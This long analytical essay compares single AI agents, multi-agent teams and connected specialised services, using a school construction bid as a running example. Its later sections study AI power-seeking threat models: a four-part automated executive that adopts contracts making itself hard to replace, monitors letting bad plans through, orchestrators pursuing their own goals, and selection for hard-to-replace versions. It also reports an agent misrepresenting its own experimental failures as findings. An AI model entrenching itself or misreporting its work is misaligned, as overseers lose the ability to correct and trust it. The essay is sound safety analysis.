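The agents in the sepsis task had the same goals, but if every subcontractor on the school project had its own agent, the agents' goals would differ. Paliskara and colleagues tested groups like this, in which each agent serves one person but all of them draw on something shared, and compared them with a single agent that served everybody. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four settings.

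| Setting and measure | One agent for everybody | One agent per person | One agent per person, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent, except in the largest groups |
| Queue for merging code changes: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Full clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95% |

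The agents sharing a computing budget worked through MCP and could find and message each other, but many did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value made a large difference. In the merge queue, telling every agent the release manager's priorities and which change to drop was enough.

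In the clinic's harder scenarios, the facts about each urgent patient arrived over several calls, sometimes to different agents. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed to book a patient in time, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, so lost information wasn't always the problem. The agents preferred booking a later date to moving someone's routine appointment. Three instructions about booking procedure raised the teams' success rate from 71% to 95%. The single agent succeeded 84% of the time without those instructions, which might have helped it too, so these results don't show that teams are better.

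In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips, and one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request had reached that agent's working text by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases, because messages could wait in a queue. Paliskara and colleagues then changed the MCP server to block the order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed attempts by Opus 5 with this change, the agents honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. A connection can therefore help an agent get the context it needs, as well as carry data, if its designer knows which context matters.

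That condition makes these remedies less useful for one-off work. Each was easy to apply, but people had to study hundreds of failures to find it. Adding a lead agent rescued the computing budget but didn't help with the shared meals when only that agent could place the order. A clinic that books patients every day can investigate its failures this way, but the building firm has only one school and two weeks to work with.

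Another weakness of copies of one model is that they tend to make the same choice at the same moment. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs in total. Groups using a model called Sol averaged 6.0 jobs. Giving each agent a different private number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. The different numbers were useful only because they gave the agents a basis for making different choices. Separately trained specialists might need less of this help.

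### Small specialised models

The experiments so far give agents different jobs but not different training. The best-known argument for training them differently is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper associated with the chip maker NVIDIA. It defines a small model as one that can run fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

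Most requests an agent sends to its language model, the argument goes, are repetitive and narrow. Extracting a deadline from a letter, for example, doesn't require a general-purpose model. Developers can record these requests and use them to train a small model for each kind. A small model trained on only one output format should also make fewer formatting mistakes. Large models would still handle open-ended reasoning and conversation, and perhaps direct the small ones.

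Suppose preparing a bid takes 1,000 requests to a large model at 2p each, or £20. If small models can handle 900 of them at a twentieth of the price, the cost falls to £2.90. A company that prepares a million documents a year would save about £17 million, which would pay for a lot of training. A firm that bids for nine schools would save about £154, and one afternoon spent correcting a small model's misreading would cancel that saving.

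The paper itself raises the main objection, that a large model of the same generation usually understands language better, even within a narrow task. Its evidence for small models is mostly their scores on separate skills, such as writing code and following instructions. These scores support the claim that specialists can do the separate tasks, but they don't measure how well the specialists work together. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that also favours small models by default, says that the bottleneck in such systems is often orchestration and moving data in and out. If so, using cheaper specialists reduces spending but doesn't remove the bottleneck.

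Cognition has had mixed results from combining different models. In 2024 many coding products had a large model describe a change and a small model make it. The small model often misinterpreted descriptions that were slightly ambiguous, and by 2025 a single model usually did both. Cognition later tried the reverse, letting its own fast coding model, SWE-1.5, query a stronger model for guidance. SWE-1.5 was poor at choosing when to send a query and what to put in it, so the gain was small. Yan expects training to fix this, and Cognition plans to train future models with such exchanges in mind, which would be a form of the joint tuning Drexler suggested to Shah.

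Yan reports that pairing Claude with GPT worked better, with real gains on the trickiest problems, because one model might be better at debugging and the other at writing tests. The models come from different companies and were trained differently, but both are very general, so the result supports combining diverse strong models more than combining narrow specialists.

Kim and colleagues also tested some mixed teams, but only on web research. Orchestrated teams that mixed stronger and weaker models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. In all three companies' model families, a strong model was more useful as a worker than as the orchestrator. This fits poorly with Drexler's picture of large models directing smaller ones, but the weaker workers were just less capable general models with no specialist training.

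Most of these experiments therefore measure the losses from dividing work but leave out the main benefit Drexler expects from it in CAIS, which is specialized expertise. A copy of Claude that plays the lawyer has the same legal knowledge as the copy that plays the estimator, so every hand-off between them risks losing information and adds no expertise. A model trained on thousands of construction contracts might have enough expertise to make up for that loss. It might also lose more at each hand-off, because copies of one model tend to interpret a sentence the same way and different models may not.

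A fairer test would give the same long job, with a late amendment, to one general agent and to an orchestrator with separately trained specialists. Both sides would have the same budget, which would have to cover the cost of training the specialists. It would also matter how many different jobs the specialists then had to do, because a firm whose models were excellent at schools but useless at hospitals would have to pay for integration again.

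## How far single agents can carry a long workflow

Giving the whole school bid to one general agent avoids the losses at hand-offs, but the integration argument supports using such planners only if they can complete the job alone. Preparing the bid might take several hundred small actions, such as opening a file or copying a figure, and a mistake in any one of them could end up in the price.

### How errors compound

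Step reliability is the probability that a system completes one step of a workflow correctly. Suppose a system has step reliability p, makes its mistakes independently and never repairs one. Its chance of getting n steps right in a row is then pⁿ, the same multiplication as in O-ring production. That chance falls to one half when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Step reliability | Steps until the chance of an unbroken run falls to 90% | Steps until it falls to 50% |
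|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 7 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step by a factor of ten lets it complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% can therefore turn an agent that fails at most bids into one that completes most of them, though the improvement may look tiny on a test of single steps. But a firm that wants nine sound bids out of ten can trust the agent with only about a seventh as many steps as a firm that will accept even odds.

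### From steps to time horizons

The formula is hard to apply because there is no natural way to count the steps in a bid. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It gave AI models about 170 research and software-engineering tasks, timed skilled people on the same tasks, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeded half the time, called its 50% time horizon. In March 2025 the best horizon was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. An agent taking METR's tests can run its code and fix what fails. But the instructions contain most of what it needs, it doesn't have to negotiate with anyone, and the requirements don't change.

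Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that these results could be explained by a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of eight hours would succeed at 25% of 16-hour tasks and 6% of 32-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

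By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which added a second parameter, k. If T is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, the success rate is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

The risk per minute is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Estimates of k were clearly below 1 for every AI model, usually close to 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much longer horizons, but k had hardly changed. The table applies these values to an agent and a person who both have an eight-hour horizon.

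| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 16% | 28% |

So agents are better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse at short ones. The weakness on short tasks matters more to a firm that wants to stop checking the agent's work. With k at 0.6, the agent in the table reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about 25 seconds. METR's own curve, which fits the data slightly better, would put that length at roughly eight minutes by Ord's comparison, about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows which estimate is right, although much useful work needs reliability of around 99%.

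A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same falling risk even if agents never recovered from their mistakes. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% risk of failure per step on half its tasks and a constant 10% risk on the other half. Its average risk starts at 5.5% per step. After twenty steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%. METR's data also cover separate tasks of different lengths, so they can't show at what point in a task an agent went wrong.

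### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

The simple formula treats every mistake as fatal. A bid manager makes plenty of mistakes and corrects most of them before anyone else sees the bid. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its own mistakes in time, its effective error rate per step drops from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). Take a job of 200 steps in which the system makes a mistake at 1% of them:

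| Share of mistakes repaired in time | Chance that the finished job is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Half | 37% |
| Nine in ten | 82% |

An adaptive planner can repair mistakes that its designers did not foresee, which a fixed pipeline cannot do. If the pipeline catches half of its mistakes and the planner catches nine in ten, the planner can make five times as many mistakes and leave the same number uncaught.

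Late repairs may be impossible, though. The agent can keep revising a spreadsheet, but it can't unsend the message telling the client that the firm never works weekends. And a system that misunderstood the job may misunderstand it again when checking its work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra gave those models too few tokens to work with, and 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The results contained evidence of the mistake, but GPT-6 Astra presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who had run such experiments before would probably have suspected the set-up.

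Mistakes also spread to any work that depends on them. OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work built on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It revised fourteen others the same day. Those errors were found within a day, but a wrong assumption about labour costs might go unnoticed until the builders were on site.

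Agents can repair faults well when the faults are easy to see. The Rundown AI also reports a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken software pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A broken pipeline is a clear sign that something is wrong, whereas nobody would notice the contradiction about weekends without comparing two documents.

### Tests on whole pieces of work

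Several tests try to measure how well AI does whole jobs, but most leave out what makes the September amendment difficult. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, draws its tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The model gets the reference files and one attempt, so it doesn't have to find out what the client wants, talk to anybody or revise its work when something changes. At launch, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half the comparisons.

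In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing the fields an AI test covers by their share of the economy or from the government's list of occupations. They argue that the strongest models will matter most in a few fields, and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model. Their test has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. An average score can hide a step that a model does poorly, and a firm that gives the model a whole workflow will get poor work at that step.

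The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver what the customer paid for, without asking the customer anything. In 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, according to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard and about 36% were incomplete or malformed. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ability, but they do show that a model could get far on separate skills while still failing to complete most paid jobs.

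Epoch's own test is much more recent and requires models to gather context and use tools. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results by the standards they apply to each other. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

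Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for changes, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The models may also have met the easier standards and missed the harder ones. For example, they proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. They generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or picking up a house style from examples.

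In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were also at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on the job. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

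Epoch's tasks end in a chart, an analysis or a draft, so they involve little bargaining with other people. The scores also don't separately measure how a model copes when the request changes. ORGWorld comes closer to testing a case like the amendment, because it puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the other sixteen models completed fewer than 20%.

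This is the best evidence so far that a single agent can revise its work as circumstances change. Most of the models tested still lack this ability, which shows how recent it is. However, the workday is simulated, and a simulated colleague is probably easier to deal with than an undecided client.

Agents have also become better at operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulation. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An agent that can fill in forms and update customer records on screen needs fewer special connectors, whether it runs the whole bid or only moves figures between the firm's six tools.

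### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

A test has to guess what real work is like, but an AI company can count what happens to the work its staff hand over. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
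|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed at the longer tasks more often than they would if the risk were constant. If typical lengths are three and six hours, an agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks would succeed at 21% of six-hour tasks under constant risk, and at about 31% with k at 0.6. The actual rate was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5% and 11%, against an actual 13%. These figures give rough support for Ord's revised view from a source other than METR's tests, though researchers don't choose tasks at random and may hand over only the long ones that look manageable.

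For the same reason, the improvement since March can't all be attributed to better agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures overstate the progress if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent, and understate it if they now trust agents with harder jobs.

The variation between kinds of work matters as much as the average. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is useless. Trying the agent first would then save an average of about 1.9 hours per task at a 79% success rate, but only 15 minutes at 25%.

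| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 hours 45 minutes | 8% |
| 46% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 29% |
| 79% | 1 hour 8 minutes | 62% |

If checking took 45 minutes instead, using the agent at a 25% success rate would save no time. Failed attempts often contain something useful, so the real savings could be larger, but the harm from a single undetected failure could outweigh all the savings.

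An agent that can complete a long task may still need human help along the way. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's agents had reached the level of a "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A planner that needed help this often could not replace the building firm's bid manager, who would have to keep an eye on it.

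OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable even so. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells agents. They also use agents on a scale that few builders could justify. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, far more than a bid manager earns.

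### Whether automation arrives task by task or everywhere at once

METR's results suggest that AI automates work abruptly. A model nearly always succeeds at tasks well below its horizon and nearly always fails at tasks well above it, so a whole class of jobs can go from impossible to routine within a year or two. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call this a crashing wave. They looked for it across ordinary occupations and found something more like a rising tide, with AI improving gradually at short and long tasks together.

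The researchers started from the tasks in O*NET, the government database of occupations, and kept those that a language model could plausibly make at least 10% faster to complete. They wrote realistic examples of each task, had AI models complete them, and asked people with experience of the job to rate the results from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits as at least minimally sufficient. The March 2026 results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

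Success fell surprisingly little as tasks got longer. Making an average task ten times as long lowered the success rate only from 60% to about 52%. With a constant risk of failure, the rate would have fallen to 0.6%, and with k at 0.6, to 13%. In most groups of occupations, length had no clear effect. The kind of work mattered more, with average success ranging from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, counting only the parts of those jobs that involve text.

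The two studies may differ because they measure different kinds of length. A program usually has to work as a whole, so one bad step can make it fail METR's test, whereas a long report with a weak paragraph can still be minimally sufficient. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope could reflect how many steps in a task depend on one another. If so, many long office tasks are long because they contain a lot of loosely connected work, which is much easier than responding to an amendment that affects the schedule, the price and the legal terms in turn. Raters also have a harder time finding every mistake in a week's work than in an hour's, which could make the curve look flatter than it is.

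The models in this study produced one piece of text for each request, with the context included in the request, and nobody changed the requirements afterwards, so the study did not test an agent on a workflow. It is good evidence that AI can do many of the separate steps of office work, but it provides little evidence about whether people or AI will connect those steps.

Mertens and colleagues forecast that if progress continued at the pace of 2024 and 2025, models would reach success rates of 80% to 95% on most of these tasks by 2029, but near-perfect success would take several years longer. At those rates, a bid that required six such steps in a row would have a 26% to 74% chance of being sound, assuming that failures were independent and nothing was repaired. If models improved this broadly, the building firm would get six decent tools and a decent planner at about the same time, but it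 would still have to supervise them all. Mertens and colleagues regard their forecast as a fast scenario. However, the newest models they tested were of the GPT-5 generation, and OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks at least doubled in the seven months to October 2026, so 2029 could be too late an estimate for some kinds of work.

Even when AI improves steadily at individual tasks, the way firms work can change suddenly, because a firm may hand over several steps at once when it becomes worthwhile for AI to do the whole chain. Workers could therefore get less warning than they might expect from the steady progress.

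### What is left once agents can finish a day's work

Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers whose experiments wouldn't run on the company's systems. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026, and that one team ended its sessions, because coding agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. Getting an experiment to run on somebody else's infrastructure is an integration cost, and general agents have lowered it here. But OpenAI builds agents and controls all its own software, which makes it about the most favourable setting possible.

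Deciding what to do has changed much less. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. This doesn't prove that the agents couldn't plan research, because researchers may prefer to do it themselves or may not trust an agent with a decision that commits millions of dollars of computing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

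The researchers were less sure how long this would last. In interviews, they complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop", and they credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said that for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about training. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

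Outside AI companies, much of the work left for people isn't done at a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He points out that this leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people, and that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many.

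The bid also takes two weeks, so even an agent that could reliably finish day-long tasks would need a person or another system to set ten of them in a row and decide after each one whether the plan still made sense. A more capable agent could do that too if it had access to the client's messages, the power to change the plan and permission to submit the price. The firm can grant the first two at fairly little risk, because a person can still undo a bad plan. A submitted price on a £5 million contract is harder to undo, so a sensible director might keep the final signature long after the agent had become better than the bid manager at all the earlier work.

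## Whether well-connected tools become a planner themselves

Suppose the building firm's six tools pass work to one another, redo whatever an amendment affects and deliver a finished bid. The director can give the combined system an objective, and it will work out a plan and carry it out. A director who has final approval may still think of the system as a set of tools. But if planning and acting in this way makes it an agentic planner, easy integration won't keep planners out of the economy, because connecting tools is one way to build them.

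### A chief executive made of parts

Carlsmith gives a toy example. A company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning, and it builds four systems:

- One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
- One generates plans that the predictor expects to lead to high earnings.
- One predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
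- One breaks the chosen plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to further systems.

None of the four parts needs to have the goal of raising earnings by legal and ethical means. But together they use a model of the world to choose actions and then carry them out, so Carlsmith counts the whole as an agentic planner with strategic awareness. The company designed the parts to produce this planning.

The company might connect the parts with a rule such as "among the plans with at least a 95% predicted chance of approval by the judges, carry out the one with the highest predicted earnings". The objective is in that rule, so an engineer who inspected only the four parts could miss it.

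The strategic awareness would probably come from the earnings predictor. To forecast earnings over many years, it has to represent what the company could do with more power over its suppliers or regulators. It may also have to represent what would happen if the company stopped using the AI. Suppose one plan includes long contracts that make the AI very expensive to replace. If the predictor forecasts that the plan will be profitable and the judges would see nothing wrong with a long contract, the four systems will carry it out and become harder to remove, although none of them had that aim.

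Testing each part separately would make the combined system look safer than it is. Suppose the generator produces 10,000 plans, the judges would reject 2,000 of them if they fully understood the plans, and the third system catches 99% of those 2,000, so 20 bad plans get through. If breaking the rules is profitable, the plan with the highest predicted earnings could easily be one of those 20.

To Carlsmith, a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking or persuasion, seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. But he notes that specialists can be harder to coordinate, which is why people prefer one personal assistant to separate ones for email, travel and research. A well-coordinated set of specialists may act as a general agent. Some of the safety of narrow tools therefore comes from the difficulty of combining them, and better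 integration would remove that safety.

### When a group counts as one agent

Drexler rejects the idea that a system of capable AI agents must behave like one big agent, and calls the case for it "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to add up the goals of several agents, and rational agents can interact in ways that leave all of them worse off. Agents can also compete or criticise each other's proposals, which helps the customer. The building firm could send a price to a rival estimating service for a second opinion, which it couldn't do if all the services were really one agent.

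These arguments count against the claim that well-connected tools must become a planner, but not against the claim that they can. Drexler accepts that somebody could combine services into anything up to a unitary general agent. His target here is an agent that maximises a single utility function (a score for how good each outcome is). Carlsmith's planners needn't maximise one, so the four-part chief executive is compatible with both their views.

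Drexler is more worried about agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He writes that no clear line separates agents from non-agents, and that connected services might develop risky behaviour of this kind. He asks for research on how to design stable and transparent systems, and on how agents work, so that designers can recognise the danger.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a formal test for whether a group is a collective agent. A group passes if a simpler model that treats it as one rational agent correctly predicts its behaviour, including how that behaviour changes when someone alters the parts or their surroundings. They apply the test to actor-critic, a common AI design in which the critic tries to predict the reward for each action and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. They prove that, for a one-step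 decision, the pair behaves like a single agent maximising the reward, although neither part is itself doing so. The pair closely resembles Carlsmith's earnings predictor and plan generator.

They also simulated 1,000 citizens across five countries that voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, their error was 89% lower than if they had assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9% higher. So how closely a country of voters resembles an agent can depend on the rule that combines the votes.

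One of their theorems gives the building firm little reassurance, though it seems to favour fixed pipelines. Under certain technical conditions, parts that each follow a fixed rule, whatever happens elsewhere, cannot form a collective agent in any interesting sense. But a single AI model that has stopped learning also follows a fixed rule in this sense, even if the rule produces excellent plans from whatever the model reads.

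*Critique of Agent Model*, a paper from June 2026, uses a stricter definition, under which true agency requires goals, identity and decision-making inside the system itself. By that standard, the four-part chief executive might not be an agent, even though it would sign the same contracts as one.

There is little evidence that connected tools will become a planner by accident. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of termites: it might be unreasonable to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony could predict its behaviour very well. Termites, however, evolved this coordination over millions of years. AI agents working in teams have often done their own parts well while neglecting the overall job, which suggests that connecting parts doesn't automatically make them pursue a common goal. A developer that sells finished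 bids will try to fix this neglect, so a planner seems much more likely to be built on purpose than to arise by accident.

### Who keeps the strategic decisions

Drexler expects people to go on making the important choices even when AI does most of the work. He thinks competition will push people to hand fast, tactical decisions to AI, as in missile guidance and financial trading. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, because a plan that runs for years gains little from being chosen a few hours sooner. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could pick one by instinct.

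In the building firm, this argument works well for the director but poorly for the bid manager. If the director takes an hour to decide whether a 4% margin is acceptable, removing that hour from a two-week process saves almost nothing. But if the bid manager approves eight hand-offs and each waits half a working day for an answer, the approvals take up four of the ten working days. If a rival starts producing bids in three days and clients like it, the firm will want to drop the approvals, even though checking the hand-offs is how the manager would have noticed that the new schedule broke the promise about weekends.

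Like Branwen, Carlsmith expects this pressure to grow as AI systems improve. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo extends the argument to chief executives, saying there is no reason to keep one who can't improve on one AI's advice or another AI's execution. He expects the narrow systems to then merge into one that decides and acts, possibly with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and thinks it is a more relevant threat than the others people discuss.

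Much depends on whether the person's decisions improve on the AI's. Suppose the director overrules the AI on ten bids a year, and the firm gains £20,000 each time the director is right and loses £20,000 each time the AI is right. If the director is right seven times out of ten, the firm gains £80,000 a year. If the AI improves until the director is right only three times out of ten, the firm loses £80,000 a year by letting the director overrule it.

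Some choices aren't forecasts, though. An owner may turn down a profitable school because it is too far from home, and better forecasting wouldn't make that a mistake. An AI system could learn to predict the owner's wishes, much as one of Carlsmith's four systems predicts the judges' opinions, but the owner would still have a reason to want to make the final decision. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for people who own what they run. A hired chief executive is in a weaker position. Drexler acknowledges that leaders may be forced out if they lose the trust of more powerful people, and shareholders could lose trust in an executive after comparing the executive's record with the AI's.

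### The school bid built three ways

Knowing whether something is an agent isn't enough to tell how risky it is. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits agency into goals, planning, awareness of the situation and the capacity to act, which different systems can supply. The school bid can be broken down in a similar way. Four properties seem to matter most for the risk that Carlsmith describes: where the objective is, whether any part can model its own power, what the system remembers, and whether a person can stop the work between steps.

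| | Separate tools and a bid manager | Services under an AI orchestrator | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | In the manager's head | In the orchestrator's instructions and training | In the agent's instructions and training |
| Model of its own power | The tools don't need one | The orchestrator probably has one | The agent probably has one |
| Memory | The manager's memory and the firm's files | Shared plans and files | Its working history, notes and files |
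| Stopping between steps | Work stops unless the manager moves it on | Work continues unless the firm adds a stop | Work continues unless the firm adds a stop |

In most rows, the orchestrated services look more like the single agent than like the separate tools. Splitting the work between a pricing service and a legal service makes little difference if one component has the objective and can call both.

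The orchestrator would also be the most powerful component, even though it does none of the specialist work. The estimating tool needs only the schedule and the price lists, but the orchestrator may need access to the firm's mailbox and every draft, and perhaps a password for submitting the bid. It is also likely to be a general language model, with the broad knowledge that strategic awareness requires. Ngo worried about this component because an overseer with its own goals could pursue them through the services it coordinates.

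Memory can persist even if every service keeps no data between calls. If the orchestrator writes "ask for permission to email the client directly" in the plan file, the next call will read it. But a person can also read that file and delete the line, which is an advantage over memory stored inside a model.

A single agent may have some of the same advantages. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a learned core connected to engineered software. That software holds much of the record of what the agent is doing and the rules that control it. A firm could program it to block an email until somebody approves it. The paper contrasts these agents with bounded services and more integrated agents, and treats the choice between the three as a trade-off between autonomy, robustness and oversight. If future agents keep more of their plans inside the learned core,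 people will have fewer opportunities to intervene.

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues for separating the work of exploring plans, choosing among them, managing the project, doing the tasks, reporting and auditing, instead of merging it all into one opaque process. But he notes that his proposal describes roles, not the systems that fill them. One AI model could fill every role except the one reserved for a person, so a firm could formally adopt the structure and still have a planner that audits itself.

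### A dilemma for both sides

If joined tools can plan, it is misleading to compare the cost of joining tools with the cost of a planner. The better comparison is between arrangements that plan and arrangements that don't. Let W again be what the building firm would gain in a year if AI handled the whole workflow. Let F be the yearly cost of doing this with a fixed pipeline, S the cost with services under a planning orchestrator, and P the cost with a single agent. The firm's incentive to use a planner of either kind is

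min(W, F) − min(S, P).

Suppose W is £40,000, F is £30,000 and P is £35,000. Without an orchestrator, the fixed pipeline is the cheapest option by £5,000. Then a vendor starts selling cheap coordination, and S falls to £12,000. The firm now saves £18,000 a year by choosing a planner, although single agents are no cheaper than before. If vendors had instead agreed on a file format that brought F down to £12,000, the firm would have had no incentive to switch. So cheaper integration can make a firm more or less likely to choose a planner, depending on whether it makes fixed connections cheaper or lets an AI system decide what to connect.

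High integration costs are a reason to build single agents, while the low costs Drexler expects would make it easier to assemble a planner from services. Low costs alone therefore can't show that planners will be rare. But not every fear about single agents necessarily applies to a planner made of services, because people may be able to read its plans and its components can check each other. Despite his criticism, Ngo thinks superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent.

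Services might therefore do more to weaken Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build planners that don't seek power, than his second, about incentives. Demand for planners could stay as strong while the planners became safer. Halving his probability for either premise would halve the product of all six.

A set of connected services could become a planner without anyone noticing. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that general AI may first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents with complementary skills, which form group agents much as people form companies. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an operator can tip a population of agents into system-wide coordination just by improving how they pass messages. The agents themselves don't change, so tests of each agent's abilities would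 miss the shift. The model still needs evidence from real systems, but it identifies a plausible weakness in safety testing, since a laboratory may thoroughly test an AI system months before a customer connects it to others.

### Bounded goals and human checkpoints

Giving the orchestrator only small, short-term goals might avoid this problem. A goal such as "Submit a bid by the 14th with a margin of at least 6%" leaves it little time to gain power and little reason to keep it after that date. Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives could well help, though a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

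He also expects demand for longer ones, because companies will want to automate the pursuit of their long-term aims. After a few successful bids, the building firm may ask for a system that keeps it in work for the next five years. The firm could still use bounded services like Shah's plan maker, but limiting how long a service runs doesn't limit how far ahead it plans, and an hour may be enough to produce a five-year plan.

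Long-term goals can also enter through selection. If the vendor tests ten versions of the orchestrator every month and keeps the one whose customers renew most often, it may end up with a version that is good at making itself hard to replace, even though each bid would still have a bounded goal. Drexler recognises this kind of danger, noting that evolutionary pressure can produce powerful agents from simpler systems.

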